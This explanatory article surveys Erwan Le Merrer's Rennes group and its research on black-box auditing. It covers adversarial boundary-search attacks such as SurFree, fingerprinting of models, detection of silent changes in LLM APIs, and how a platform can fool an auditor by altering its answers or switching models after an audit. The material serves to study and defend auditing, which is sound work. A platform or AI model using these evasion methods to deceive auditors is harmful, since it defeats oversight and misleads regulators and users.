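# Erwan Le Merrer's doctoral students and black-box auditing research at Rennes

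## The researchers, the three theses and the argument they start from

Erwan Le Merrer is a computer scientist at the Rennes centre of Inria, the French national research institute for digital science. He studies algorithms that companies run on their own servers, such as those that rank search results, recommend videos or score loan applications. An outsider can send these systems a request and read the answer but can't see how they produce it. On his own page, Le Merrer describes his question as "what can or cannot be audited/evaluated, and how". In a good part of the work, he and his students prove that certain checks fail, then look for the smallest extra assumption that would make them work.

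Le Merrer came to black-box auditing from distributed systems. His dblp page lists papers from 2006 on, and the early ones deal with peer-to-peer networks and storage. Gilles Trédan, a researcher at the CNRS laboratory LAAS in Toulouse, has written with him since 2008, and around 2016 the two began to study ranking and recommendation services from the outside. Teddy Furon, also of Inria Rennes, became a co-author in 2020, and François Taïani in 2024.

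### Three doctorates

Thibault Maho wrote his thesis with Furon and Le Merrer in Linkmedia, a Rennes team that works on multimedia. IRISA, the Rennes computer science laboratory, announced it as a study of attacks on image classifiers by someone who can send only a limited number of queries. Such an attacker may try to copy the model or look for adversarial examples, which are images deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier answer wrongly. Maho's papers with the two researchers run from 2020 to 2023 and include work on fingerprinting, which means recognising a model from its answers.

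Maho treated the person sending the queries as the threat. In the two later theses, that person is the auditor, and the company answering the queries is under suspicion.

Augustin Godinot worked under Trédan and Le Merrer, with Taïani and with PEReN, the French state's expert unit for digital regulation. His thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, which he defended on 10 February 2026, deals with audits of companies that may deceive the auditor. It probably grew out of a 2022 thesis proposal with the same two directors and state partner, *Auditing the mutations of online AI-models*. In that proposal, Verney, Le Merrer and Trédan started from the problem that a company may retrain or patch its model the day after an audit. Auditors could already test whether a model had changed. The three researchers wanted a distance that would also show how much it had changed, using few queries, and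 if possible whether it had moved towards or away from what the law requires. They also asked how a company could spoil the measurement. Godinot worked on both problems, with a test for model change that needs few resources and an analysis of what an auditor must know to resist manipulated answers.

Jade Garcia Bourrée began her doctorate in October 2022 under Le Merrer, Trédan and Benoît Rottembourg of Inria. Her subjects include audits that compare two data sources and methods for tracing leaked graph data. In November 2025 she still described herself as a doctoral student and was looking for a postdoctoral position from spring 2026.

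The 2022 proposal named WIDE, a distributed-systems team at Inria Rennes, as host. In 2024 Inria and the University of Rennes created ARTISHAU, a team for the security, traceability and audit of AI, with Furon as its contact. It is unclear whether ARTISHAU still exists. Its entry in RNSR, the French registry of research units, *ARTISHAU Intelligence artificielle* (2024), marks it as closed without giving a closing date, but Le Merrer still named it as his team in May 2026. The collaboration continues, and LAAS-CNRS's *Trustworthy systems* lists a paper by Timothée Chauvin, Le Merrer, Taïani and others at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, on detecting changes in language models behind a commercial interface.

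### What the auditor sees and what she measures

Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its training data. An audit is an independent check of the system against stated expectations, meant to hold its provider accountable. The provider, here called the platform, is the company or body that runs the model and answers the auditor's queries. The inputs the auditor sends make up the audit set.

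What she computes from the answers is often the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable decision. For a model A and a sensitive attribute s, such as sex, it is

P(A(x) = 1 | s = 1) − P(A(x) = 1 | s = 0).

Suppose an auditor sends a bank's model the files of 100 men and 100 women, and the model grants loans to 45 of the men and 30 of the women. The gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points.

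That figure depends on several assumptions. In *Algorithmic audits of AIs*, a lecture to students, Le Merrer (2024) said that earlier methods commonly assume that the auditor knows the population the inputs should represent, that neither group is extremely small, and that the model stays the same between queries. He then discussed a more basic assumption, that the platform answers truthfully. A bank that knows it is talking to an auditor could grant loans to 40 men and 40 women in the audit set and keep treating everyone else as it did before.

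### The bouncer problem

One proposed way around this is to make platforms explain their decisions, which European data-protection law has encouraged. Facebook put a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button on its advertisements, but in 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues found that its explanations were incomplete and could mislead. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) asked whether even a complete explanation would be enough when it comes from the party under suspicion. They compared such a platform to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes.

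The argument starts with a platform under strict constraints. The platform must explain every decision its model makes, and each explanation must fit both the person and the outcome. The model answers either "enter" or "bounce". Its inputs are legitimate features and features the platform would rather not admit using, because using them is illegal or because they are a trade secret. A model is legitimate if changing the second group of features never changes a decision.

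An explanation must also work as a logical reason, so if "white shoes" explains a refusal, then white shoes always lead to refusal. If explanations really had this form, anyone could tell whether a decision relied on a forbidden feature by reading the reasons.

The user cannot check the "always". She can confirm that she wore white shoes and did not get in, but she cannot learn from her own case what happens to other people in white shoes. Whatever decision she received, some legitimate rule would have produced it. Le Merrer and Trédan show this by pairing every possible legitimate rule with its opposite, the rule that returns the other answer in every case. Exactly one rule in each pair gives the answer she got, so half of all legitimate rules are compatible with her experience, and an explanation drawn from any of them will look right to her. An honest platform and a dishonest one can therefore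 give her the same explanation.

This limits what a single explanation can prove, but explanations still have some value. A platform that names a forbidden feature has admitted to using it, and one that blames white shoes has made a claim that others can test.

The test is to look for what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, meaning two people with identical legitimate features who receive different decisions. If someone else is let in wearing white shoes, the shoes were not the reason for turning the first person away. Every discriminating model has at least one such pair, almost by definition, because without one the forbidden features would never affect a decision. An auditor might have to try every possible input to be certain of finding a pair, which is not feasible for a modern model, so in practice she tests a sample of inputs.

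Le Merrer and Trédan estimated the effort required using the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 bank customers described by 24 features. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign nationality as the four forbidden features, and trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk. They then replaced the forbidden features in real profiles with those of other real customers and counted how often the decision flipped. It flipped in 4.25% of pairs when all four features were changed at once, and in 0.27% when only sex and marital status were changed.

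If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance of missing all of them in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get that chance below 1%, an auditor needs 107 pairs in the first case and 1,704 in the second. (The published figures, 160 and 2,555, correspond to 99.9% confidence, not the 99% stated in the text.) A single incoherent pair is proof, but finding none in that many tries is only probabilistic evidence.

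The number of pairs an auditor needs falls quickly as discrimination grows. Le Merrer and Trédan derive a formula for the chance that a matched pair is incoherent. In the natural case where anyone the model accepts as a member of the disfavoured group would also be accepted, with the same legitimate features, as a member of the favoured one, this chance equals the demographic parity gap between the matched profiles. If the men and women in the bank example had the same legitimate features, 15% of pairs would then be incoherent, and the auditor would need 29 pairs for 99% confidence. With a gap of one percentage point, the auditor would need 459.

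Numbers like these look manageable for a consumer organisation, but not for a single loan applicant, who would have to file dozens of applications under invented details and could be cut off by the platform. A deeper problem is that two profiles that look identical to an auditor may differ in a lawful feature she has never heard of, and then the pair proves nothing. Andreou and colleagues counted up to 893 features in Facebook's advertising system. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, giving up some privacy, or that researchers design cryptographic proofs for explanations, which did not exist when they wrote.

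Before the journal published the argument, Kayser-Bril (2019) interviewed both researchers about their preprint for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, in *“Explainable AI” doesn't work for online services*. They told him that checks should take place at least partly on the company's premises, just as food inspectors visit a restaurant's kitchen rather than judge it by its dishes. Aleksandra Sowa, an IT compliance expert, agreed that the job needs an independent authority with the resources to investigate and to sanction. The article's headline is broader than the theorem, which covers only a single explanation from a platform willing to lie.

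### Testing Twitter's word

Researchers can test a company's public statements in the same way. Shadow banning means limiting a user's visibility without telling them. In a July 2018 blog post, Twitter denied the practice and attributed the cases users had noticed to bugs. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) worked out what the data should look like if Twitter was right. They reasoned that such bugs would strike at random, so every account would run the same risk and the affected accounts would be scattered evenly across the network.

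They checked for three kinds of restriction: the account never appears among suggestions, it does not appear in search even under its exact name, or a notice replaces its tweets. A person can confirm each detection by hand. Twitter may have used other methods that these checks miss, so the counts are a lower bound.

In April 2020 they crawled outwards from four groups of accounts: random ones, well-known bots, celebrities and members of the French parliament. From each one they followed replies and retweets for two steps, with at most 33 contacts per account, which gave a neighbourhood of up to 1,123 accounts. In total they tested more than 2.5 million profiles.

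| Starting group | Average share of restricted accounts per neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Random accounts | 2.34% |
| Bots | 1.97% |
| Celebrities | 0.74% |
| French deputies | 0.50% |

The nearly fivefold gap between random users and deputies is already hard to reconcile with an even spread. For the formal test, the researchers used only the random group, which had over 400,000 profiles in 947 neighbourhoods. They calculated how probable the number of restricted accounts in each neighbourhood would be if every account had a 2.34% chance of restriction. Many of these numbers were very improbable. In the most extreme case, 319 of a neighbourhood's 703 accounts were restricted, when about 16 would be expected. Under the bug hypothesis, the probability of that is around 10⁻³¹⁵.

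As an alternative, they borrowed a simple model from epidemiology. Each account starts out restricted with probability 1.5% and passes the restriction on to each neighbour with probability 9.55%. They chose these values to reproduce the observed restriction rates of 2.34% overall and 9.3% among the neighbours of restricted accounts. In simulations on the real neighbourhoods, the observed counts were "likely" under the epidemic model 2.68 times as often as under the bug model, and "unlikely" under the bug model 5.35 times as often as under the epidemic model.

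The evidence against evenly scattered bugs is overwhelming, but it does much less to show a deliberate policy. A faulty spam filter that misjudges accounts with similar habits would also produce clusters, because people with similar habits tend to talk to each other. The study also found that a classifier could pick out restricted accounts with 80.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, from 18 public profile features such as the number of media posts and of accounts followed. That result fits either explanation. Le Merrer warned in his 2024 lecture that the epidemic hypothesis, though far likelier than its rival, is not necessarily right. In later slides, *Antagonistic audits of AIs*, he reports that Twitter withdrew its blog post and that the matter led to a question in the European Parliament.

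### Bobby, Sherlock and the auditor's own risk

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) considers, mainly under French civil procedure, whether a court would accept such findings and what might happen to the people who collected them. Ronan Pons contributed the legal side. The paper sorts audits into two forms, with names from British policing.

In a Bobby audit, the auditor looks for a violation of one precise rule, a predicate that is either true or false of the answers. If a travel company says its site lists flights by price, she searches until she finds a more expensive flight above a cheaper one, and then she can stop. The hunt for incoherent pairs is also a Bobby audit. The method's weakness is that the auditor usually runs out of queries before finding a violation, and can then offer only a statistical bound. Some concerns also can't be written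 as predicates. A rule against showing advertisements to children under nine can be, but a rule against showing them shocking videos can't.

In a Sherlock audit, the auditor investigates how a hidden model works. The travel site says only that it sorts by "relevance", and she wants to know what that means. She writes her own inputs, uses the answers to build a surrogate (a local imitation of the hidden model), and studies the surrogate. Le Merrer and colleagues include in this category the work that predicted Uber's surge prices and the investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

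By these definitions the Twitter study looks like a mixture: a plain yes-or-no check on each account, then an open inquiry into the pattern.

Bobby audits are the simpler form but carry more legal risk, because they tend to run on real data such as photographs, CVs or user profiles. Processing personal data unlawfully can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover under the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR. Under French criminal law, collecting such data by fraudulent or unfair means can also bring up to five years in prison. The auditor may also be unable to use her evidence. French courts expect a party to obtain proof fairly, and when she has not, the judge asks whether the infringement was necessary to support the claim and proportionate to it. The judge is less likely to admit the evidence if a less intrusive audit would have found the same thing. Evidence that is admitted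 should carry weight, however, because anyone can repeat the query and see the same result.

Sherlock audits are roughly the opposite. Their inputs are invented, so they contain nobody's personal data, but their conclusions are about an imitation of the model, and the platform can always dispute how faithful the imitation is. No court had ruled on the point when the paper appeared. Le Merrer and colleagues expected such audits to be used mostly for whistleblowing.

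Neither form is safe without permission. A regulator has legal authority, and a contractor has the platform's consent. An independent researcher often has neither, and the platform's terms of use may forbid automated access, as YouTube's do. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who learn of a breach through their work, so it does not cover an academic who studies a platform from the outside. The paper identifies some possible relief in the Digital Services Act, then still a draft, which provided for yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and a national authority to which any user could complain. But the draft gave outside auditors no specific legal protection.

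Journalists picked up the bouncer analogy within weeks of the preprint. The terms Bobby and Sherlock are less widely used and appear mainly in Le Merrer's own teaching.

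## Recognising a model from its answers

An image classifier gives one label to every possible picture. If each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, the classifier divides that space into regions by label, and the decision boundary is where the label changes. The distance from a photograph to the boundary measures robustness, because the shorter it is, the less the photograph has to be altered to get a different label. Training involves chance, so even two networks with the same design and training data end up with different boundaries, which can help to identify a model.

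An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered just enough to cross a model's decision boundary. A fingerprint identifies a model that nobody altered for that purpose, while a watermark is something the owner puts into the model to recognise it later. Le Merrer worked on watermarks first. In 2017 he, Patrick Pérez and Trédan proposed fine-tuning a network so that its decision boundary carries the mark.

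### Distance to the boundary

Someone who sees only the top label has to find the boundary by trial and error. An early method from 2018 needed about a million queries for one picture from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2020 the best methods needed a few thousand. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021, got useful results with hundreds.

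Rival methods used many queries to estimate the gradient, here meaning the direction the boundary faces, and those queries brought them no closer to the photograph. SurFree is "surrogate-free" because it uses no substitute for the missing information. It does not train an imitation of the model, reconstruct confidence scores or estimate the gradient.

It relies on the boundary of a deep network being nearly flat at close range. The nearest point on a flat surface is at the foot of the perpendicular from the photograph. If a known boundary point is at distance d from the photograph, and the perpendicular makes an angle ψ with the line to that point, the boundary comes as close as d·cos ψ. The angle is unknown, but the flat shape limits where the nearest point can be, so examining many directions takes little effort.

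Maho and his supervisors tested 350 photographs on ResNet-18, a common image network. They measured distance as the Euclidean length of the change to a photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For pictures of this size, a distance of 10 means that each value typically changes by about 2.6% of the full range. With 500 queries, SurFree found the boundary within a distance of 10 for 44% of the photographs, compared with 32% for the best rival. With 2,000 queries, SurFree reached 73% and the best rival 70%. At 10,000 queries, a rival called QEBA did better, with an average distance of 2.09 compared with SurFree's 2.72.

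As a robustness test, such a search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because it may miss a closer boundary point. *Back in Black* (2021), an outside comparison of black-box attacks, describes SurFree's geometry and its reported lead at small query budgets.

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer used SurFree and two other methods to examine randomized smoothing, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. In theory, no change to the picture smaller than a certain radius can alter the result. However, the guarantee strictly applies only to a vote over infinitely many copies, and a real system can use only a limited number.

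On ResNet-50, the three methods needed changes at least 30 times larger than the guaranteed radius. The true distance lies between the two figures, because the guarantee is a lower bound and the search gives an upper one. The study also found that heavy noise and many copies, which enlarge the guarantee, make a poor practical defence. Heavy noise lowered accuracy by 12 points, compared with 3 for light noise, and added little protection. Using few copies helped, because answers near the boundary then varied from one query to the next and disrupted the search.

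*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) attributes the benefit to averaging instead. Its experiment compared the random defence with a version whose noise was fixed in advance, so that it always gave the same answer, using an attack that can see the model's gradients. With about five or more copies, the two versions were equally robust. This is compatible with the earlier result, because varying answers disrupt a kind of search that an attacker who sees gradients doesn't need. But Maho's advice to use few copies may not help against a better-informed attacker.

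Both of Maho's studies are now mostly of historical interest. They deal with image networks that were already several years old at the time, and the group has since moved from fooling models to recognising them, and from image classifiers to language models.

### Ordinary photographs as a fingerprint

Most earlier fingerprints were adversarial examples. An owner who suspected theft would craft images close to her model's decision boundary and check whether the suspect model gave the same answers. Crafting them requires full access to a model and a lot of computing, and whoever runs the suspect model can filter out or clean up strange inputs. *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023) showed that unmodified photographs are enough, because typical ImageNet models misclassify between 15% and 30% of them and make different mistakes.

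In the paper's set-up, Bob hides a model in a black box and Alice tries to find out which one it is. Bob may modify a known model by compressing or otherwise processing the incoming pictures, storing the weights less precisely (quantization), deleting some of them (pruning) or retraining the model a little. The result counts as a variant if it loses less than 15% of the original's accuracy, and all variants of one original form a family. The set-up assumes that Bob can't train a good model from scratch, since there would then be no known model for Alice to recognise.

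Alice's task is either detection or identification. In detection, she already suspects a model family and checks whether the model belongs to it. In identification, she has no suspect and must name the family or abstain.

If Alice knows that the hidden model is one she has a copy of, the task resembles the game Guess Who? She runs all her models on a large set of photographs in advance. She then sends the black box the photograph that should rule out the most candidates, eliminates every model that gave a different answer, and chooses the next photograph based on the models that remain. Successful detection took at most three queries, and identification at most five. When the black box returned its five most likely labels, one query was enough to identify 90% of the families.

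This elimination fails if Bob uses a variant that Alice has never seen, because its answers may match none of her models exactly. She then needs a statistical measure of resemblance. Simple agreement is a poor one: two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, still agree on being right or wrong for 68% of photographs. Maho and his co-authors used mutual information, which measures how much one record tells about another. For each photograph, Alice notes whether each model gave the correct label. From the two records Y and Z she computes the Rajski distance

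D = 1 − I(Y; Z) / H(Y, Z),

where I is the mutual information and H the joint entropy, the total uncertainty in the pair. The distance is 0 for identical records (as long as they contain both right and wrong answers) and 1 for independent ones. Suppose both models are right on half of the photographs and their records match on 90% of them. The distance is then 0.64, so a value well above zero can still indicate a close relative.

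The choice of photographs matters a great deal, because every model gets the easy ones right, and on very hard ones even a variant and its original answer almost at random. Photographs on which known models disagree most worked best. If Alice can base her choice only on the suspected model, she can use a mixture of 30% that it gets right and 70% that it gets wrong.

The experiments covered 35 original models and 1,046 variants. Alice set her threshold so that she wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models. In the August 2022 preprint, *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022), 100 queries detected 95.2% of true family members with the best photographs and 79.4% with randomly chosen ones. IP-Guard, a leading fingerprint made of adversarial examples, detected 66.9%. The researchers ran IP-Guard with a faster method of making the pictures, which they considered about as good as the original. In the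 journal version, the 30/70 mixture reached 95% detection with about 150 queries.

Identification took around four times as many queries as detection. After 200 queries, Alice made no wrong identifications but still abstained in about 10% of cases, because her threshold is set to protect her when the hidden model belongs to no family she knows. Randomized smoothing was Bob's best defence, but detection did not fall below 85%.

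These are empirical rates for one set of models and modifications. Alice can control how often she accuses an innocent model, but nothing limits how far a variant's answers may drift from the original's, so she can't guarantee that she will catch a copy. The method also fails on classifiers that are almost never wrong. Maho and his supervisors therefore rejected the claim by some others in the field that fingerprints could replace watermarks, which are meant to provide a guarantee.

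### A simple baseline catches up

By 2024 researchers had proposed more than a dozen fingerprinting schemes and tested them under different assumptions. In *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues found that a very simple test did about as well as the best of these schemes.

Godinot and colleagues first divided the schemes into three parts: the queries, a representation of the answers, and a rule for deciding whether two models are related. The queries may be random photographs, adversarial examples, photographs the owner's model gets wrong, or many altered versions of a few pictures. The representation may be the raw answers or a table of how similar they are to one another. The detection rule may be a distance with a threshold or a trained classifier. The researchers then recombined the parts of four existing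 schemes into about 100 new ones. Many were worse than the originals, but IP-Guard gained 10 percentage points when its adversarial examples started from photographs that the owner's model already got wrong.

The Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH) is a simple test that uses only photographs the owner's model mislabels. The owner sends one to the suspect model and counts the same wrong label as a sign of theft. The name refers to Tolstoy's line about unhappy families, because good models are right in the same way but each makes its own mistakes.

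AKH comes with a guarantee for unmodified copies. An exact copy always repeats the mistake. For a different model, the chance that one such photograph clears it is at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α),

where δ is the share of all photographs on which the two models disagree, α is the accuracy of the owner's model and α′ that of the suspect. If both are 80% accurate and they disagree on 30% of photographs, the bound is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.2, or 50%. A randomly chosen photograph would clear the suspect only 30% of the time. With ten independent mistakes, the chance that an innocent model repeats them all is below 0.1%. The guarantee does not extend to a thief who modifies the copy.

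Godinot and colleagues tested modified copies with two existing benchmarks, ModelReuse and SACBench, which contain pairs of stolen and unrelated models. With 100 queries and a 5% false positive rate, every scheme they compared detected all the exact and lightly retrained copies. Quantized copies were nearly as easy to detect. The schemes differed mainly on models that the thief had trained on the victim's answers, which is known as model extraction.

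| Scheme | Pruned copy | Trained on the victim's probabilities | Trained on the victim's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKH | 91% | 78% | 46% |
| SAC | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| ZestOfLIME | 86% | 74% | 38% |
| IP-Guard | 94% | 64% | 12% |
| ModelDiff | 94% | 59% | 14% |
| Random photographs | 71% | 46% | 7% |

AKH does not have the best result in any of these columns. SAC, which also uses mislabelled photographs, does slightly better on pruned copies and clearly better on models trained on labels. Still, AKH can be described in two sentences, and it comes close to SAC and beats most of the elaborate schemes where detection is hard.

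Easy benchmarks had hidden this, because almost any method scores well when most of the stolen models are near-exact copies, and a high average is then no evidence that the added complexity helps. SACBench's stolen models also shared many mistakes with the victim, while its unrelated models shared few, with little overlap between the two groups. This made the benchmark easy for any method that counts shared mistakes, including SAC, the method introduced with the benchmark. In ModelReuse the two groups overlap much more.

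The comparison supports Maho's choice of ordinary photographs over crafted ones, although the table does not include his scheme.

### Detecting changes in a language model

Language models can also be identified from their answers, even though they don't choose from a fixed list of 1,000 labels. In 2024 Gurvan Richardeau, Le Merrer, Camilla Penzo and Trédan adapted the game of 20 questions to decide whether two language models are the same. They asked both models harmless yes-or-no questions and compared the replies. With questions drawn at random from existing benchmarks, they could tell models apart almost perfectly within 20 questions. When they chose the questions better, they needed about half as many to separate 22 models.

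Timothée Chauvin, a later student of Le Merrer, Taïani and Trédan, studied how to tell whether the model behind an API, the interface through which customers' programs send it requests, has changed. His test should detect the small modifications that a fingerprint should survive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which he wrote with his three advisers, uses the probabilities that some APIs report for each token, the word or piece of a word the model produces. Chauvin requested one token at a time and watched for shifts in these probabilities.

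He checked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. He found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details when he asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Many APIs don't report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes to a model from its output alone, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero, the model picks the token with the highest score. A small change to the model doesn't affect the output if one token is well ahead. But when two tokens are tied,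 the output switches between them, and almost any change to the model breaks the tie. Prompts that produce such ties are called border inputs, and they lie on the decision boundary between two possible next tokens.

The theory makes this precise for small changes. For a change to the weights in direction h, the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh,

where τ is the temperature, J describes how the scores respond to the weights, and Σ describes how much the output varies. As τ approaches zero, 1/τ² grows without limit. With a single leading token, however, the variation in Σ vanishes even faster, and the ratio falls to zero. With a tie the variation remains, so the ratio goes to infinity for almost every direction of change.

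Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that give different first tokens. They sample each prompt they keep 50 times as a reference. Later checks sample five prompts three times each. One prompt would not be enough, because even an unchanged model with a two-way tie gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time.

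Rounding and small hardware irregularities make exact ties common, although in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

They then made graded changes to nine open models and compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. B3IT reached 0.90 and would cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier black-box method reached 0.88 and would cost $67, hence the reported thirtyfold saving. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of retraining.

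In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, the test found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms that the company caused one of them by redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. The other seven have no direct confirmation. The test also can't show whether a change came from the model or the hardware, or whether users would notice it. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin wants providers to disclose every change so that users can check for themselves.

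### Outside work on substituted models

B3IT compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't detect a cheaper substitute that the provider has served from the first day. Gao, Liang and Guestrin had already addressed that case in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which tests whether a sample of the API's answers and a sample from the advertised model come from the same distribution. Their test, the $67 method in Chauvin's comparison, costs more to run than B3IT, but it can check a provider's claim about which model it serves.

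Others have since made identification easier. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes a simple classifier that can often tell a large model from a smaller one of the same family almost perfectly, using a model's answers to follow-up questions. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one language model derives from another, a task close to Maho's detection of families. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses single-token outputs to check a model's identity, as Chauvin uses them to detect changes in a model.

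*Forty Questions* (2026) uses the method most similar to the 20 questions method. It identifies which of 94 models is answering from one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a color", and is correct 92.5% of the time. An audit of live endpoints with this method left four exceptions. One was a substituted model, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remain unexplained.

These papers share the Rennes group's aim of using few, harmless queries, but that does not show that the aim came from Rennes. The clearest outside use of the group's work on recognising or probing models is the discussion of SurFree in *Back in Black*. The Rennes researchers have tested an outside method for language models, but no outside group seems to have published a test of B3IT yet.

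## What an auditor must know to detect manipulated answers

Tests that check whether a model has changed can't show whether its first answers were honest. In *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot counts an audit as manipulated if even one input gets a different answer from the auditor's version of the model than from the users' version. A platform may answer the auditor honestly and then change its model, preserving only the answers the auditor recorded, or it may falsify its answers during the audit.

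Godinot gives examples of such discrepancies without claiming that anyone intended them. In 2025 observers found that the version of Llama 4 Meta had entered on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, was tuned to please voters and differed from the version it released. Meta never conceded this. Researchers also found that TikTok's interface for academics lacked some videos that anyone could watch on the website and greatly understated how many people engaged with the others.

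### A model that changes after the audit

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) addressed the first threat with a framework they called manipulation-proof auditing. The framework has two premises. The platform must stay consistent with every answer it gave in the audit, because the auditor could ask again. The auditor must also know the hypothesis class, the set of all models that a given type of model and its settings can produce. For example, all linear classifiers on a fixed list of features form one such class.

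Each answer rules out the models in the class that would have answered differently. After the audit, the platform may switch to any model that is left. The μ-diameter measures how much freedom this gives it. If μ(h) is the demographic parity gap of model h, and S is the audit set, the diameter is

max |μ(h) − μ(h′)|,

taken over all pairs of models in the class that agree with the platform's answers on S. The gap runs from −1 to 1, so the diameter runs from 0 to 2. If it is 0.05, no permitted switch can move the gap by more than five percentage points.

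A small diameter is much harder to get than a good estimate of today's gap. A few hundred random queries are enough to estimate the gap well even in a large population, as in an opinion poll. But suppose the auditor has queried half of one group, and the class contains a model for every possible pattern of answers in that group. Yan and Zhang point out that the company can still move the gap by up to 50 points by changing its answers only for people she didn't ask about.

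Knowing the class of the platform's model helps if that class is restrictive. With a linear rule on a few features, the answers to well-chosen queries determine most of the others. Yan and Zhang describe the best possible strategy, in which the auditor picks each query to minimize the number of further queries she will need after the least helpful answer. They also prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute or even approximate that number. Their practical substitute repeatedly trains models from the same class as the platform's, which is feasible for a linear model but not for a large one.

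### Models that can fit any labels

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked what remains of the framework when the class is as flexible as modern machine learning allows. Their main theorem covers a class that can fit any labels at all. In that case

diameter = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 0 queried).

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 300 in one group and 700 in the other, and an auditor queries its decisions on 10% of each group. The bank must keep those answers but can decide the rest as it likes. It can therefore move each group's approval rate by up to 0.9 (90 percentage points). Moving the two rates in opposite directions changes the gap between them by up to 1.8, out of a possible 2. To reduce this diameter to 0.1, the auditor would have to query at least 930 applicants.

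The formula contains only shares, so which individuals the auditor picks doesn't matter. In a class this flexible, the auditor learns nothing about one applicant from the answer for another. An elaborate strategy that queries 30 people from the first group and 70 from the second therefore gives the same guarantee as drawing 30 and 70 names at random. The same is true when the auditor doesn't know the class, because she then has to treat every pattern of answers as possible.

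No real model can fit any labels on every input and still predict well, so Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can fit any labels on a limited number of inputs while staying accurate on the rest. Their lower bound for this case is too weak to support their conclusion, because it is zero or negative whenever the auditor queries the same share of both groups. The reasoning behind the theorem still carries over, with a loss that grows with the model's error rate.

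Verma, Manisha and Gujar, who work outside Le Merrer's group, built on the theorem in *Fairness Auditing* (2026) and studied how far a company can widen the gap beyond what the audit found. The company can always add at least (N − B)/s to the gap, where N is the number of people whose decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of queries, and s is the size of the larger group. This bound is exact when the groups are the same size.

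Suppose a bank approves 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. It could widen the gap in approval rates by accepting the 250 rejected men and rejecting the 200 accepted women, so N is 450. After an auditor makes 100 well-chosen queries, the bank can still add 70 percentage points to the gap. If the auditor instead makes 100 random queries, 50 in each group, the bank can typically add 81.

Choosing the queries helps when only a wider gap matters, because a query about a man the bank has already accepted is wasted. It makes no difference to the diameter, because the diameter counts movement in both directions and every answer limits how the bank can change its decisions. But to choose useful queries, the auditor would need to know whom the bank accepts before asking. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues chose queries using the model's predictions on the whole dataset, and an outside auditor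 doesn't have those predictions.

### Does a platform pay for being hard to audit?

Godinot and colleagues tested how the diameter depends on capacity, meaning how well a hypothesis class can fit arbitrary labels. They measured capacity by giving the inputs random labels and checking how closely the best model in each class could match them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests covered 500 settings of four model families: linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. Using three datasets, the models predicted whether pupils would pass an exam (StudentPerf, 395 pupils), whether defendants would reoffend (COMPAS, 6,172 defendants) and whether people earned at least $50,000 (AdultIncome, 22,268 people). The auditor queried a random 10% of each dataset.

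The diameter grew with capacity on all three datasets. On StudentPerf and AdultIncome it came close to 2 for the most flexible classes. On COMPAS no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best on new data had diameters near zero, which made them easy to audit. An honest platform that wants a good model would therefore probably choose an auditable one.

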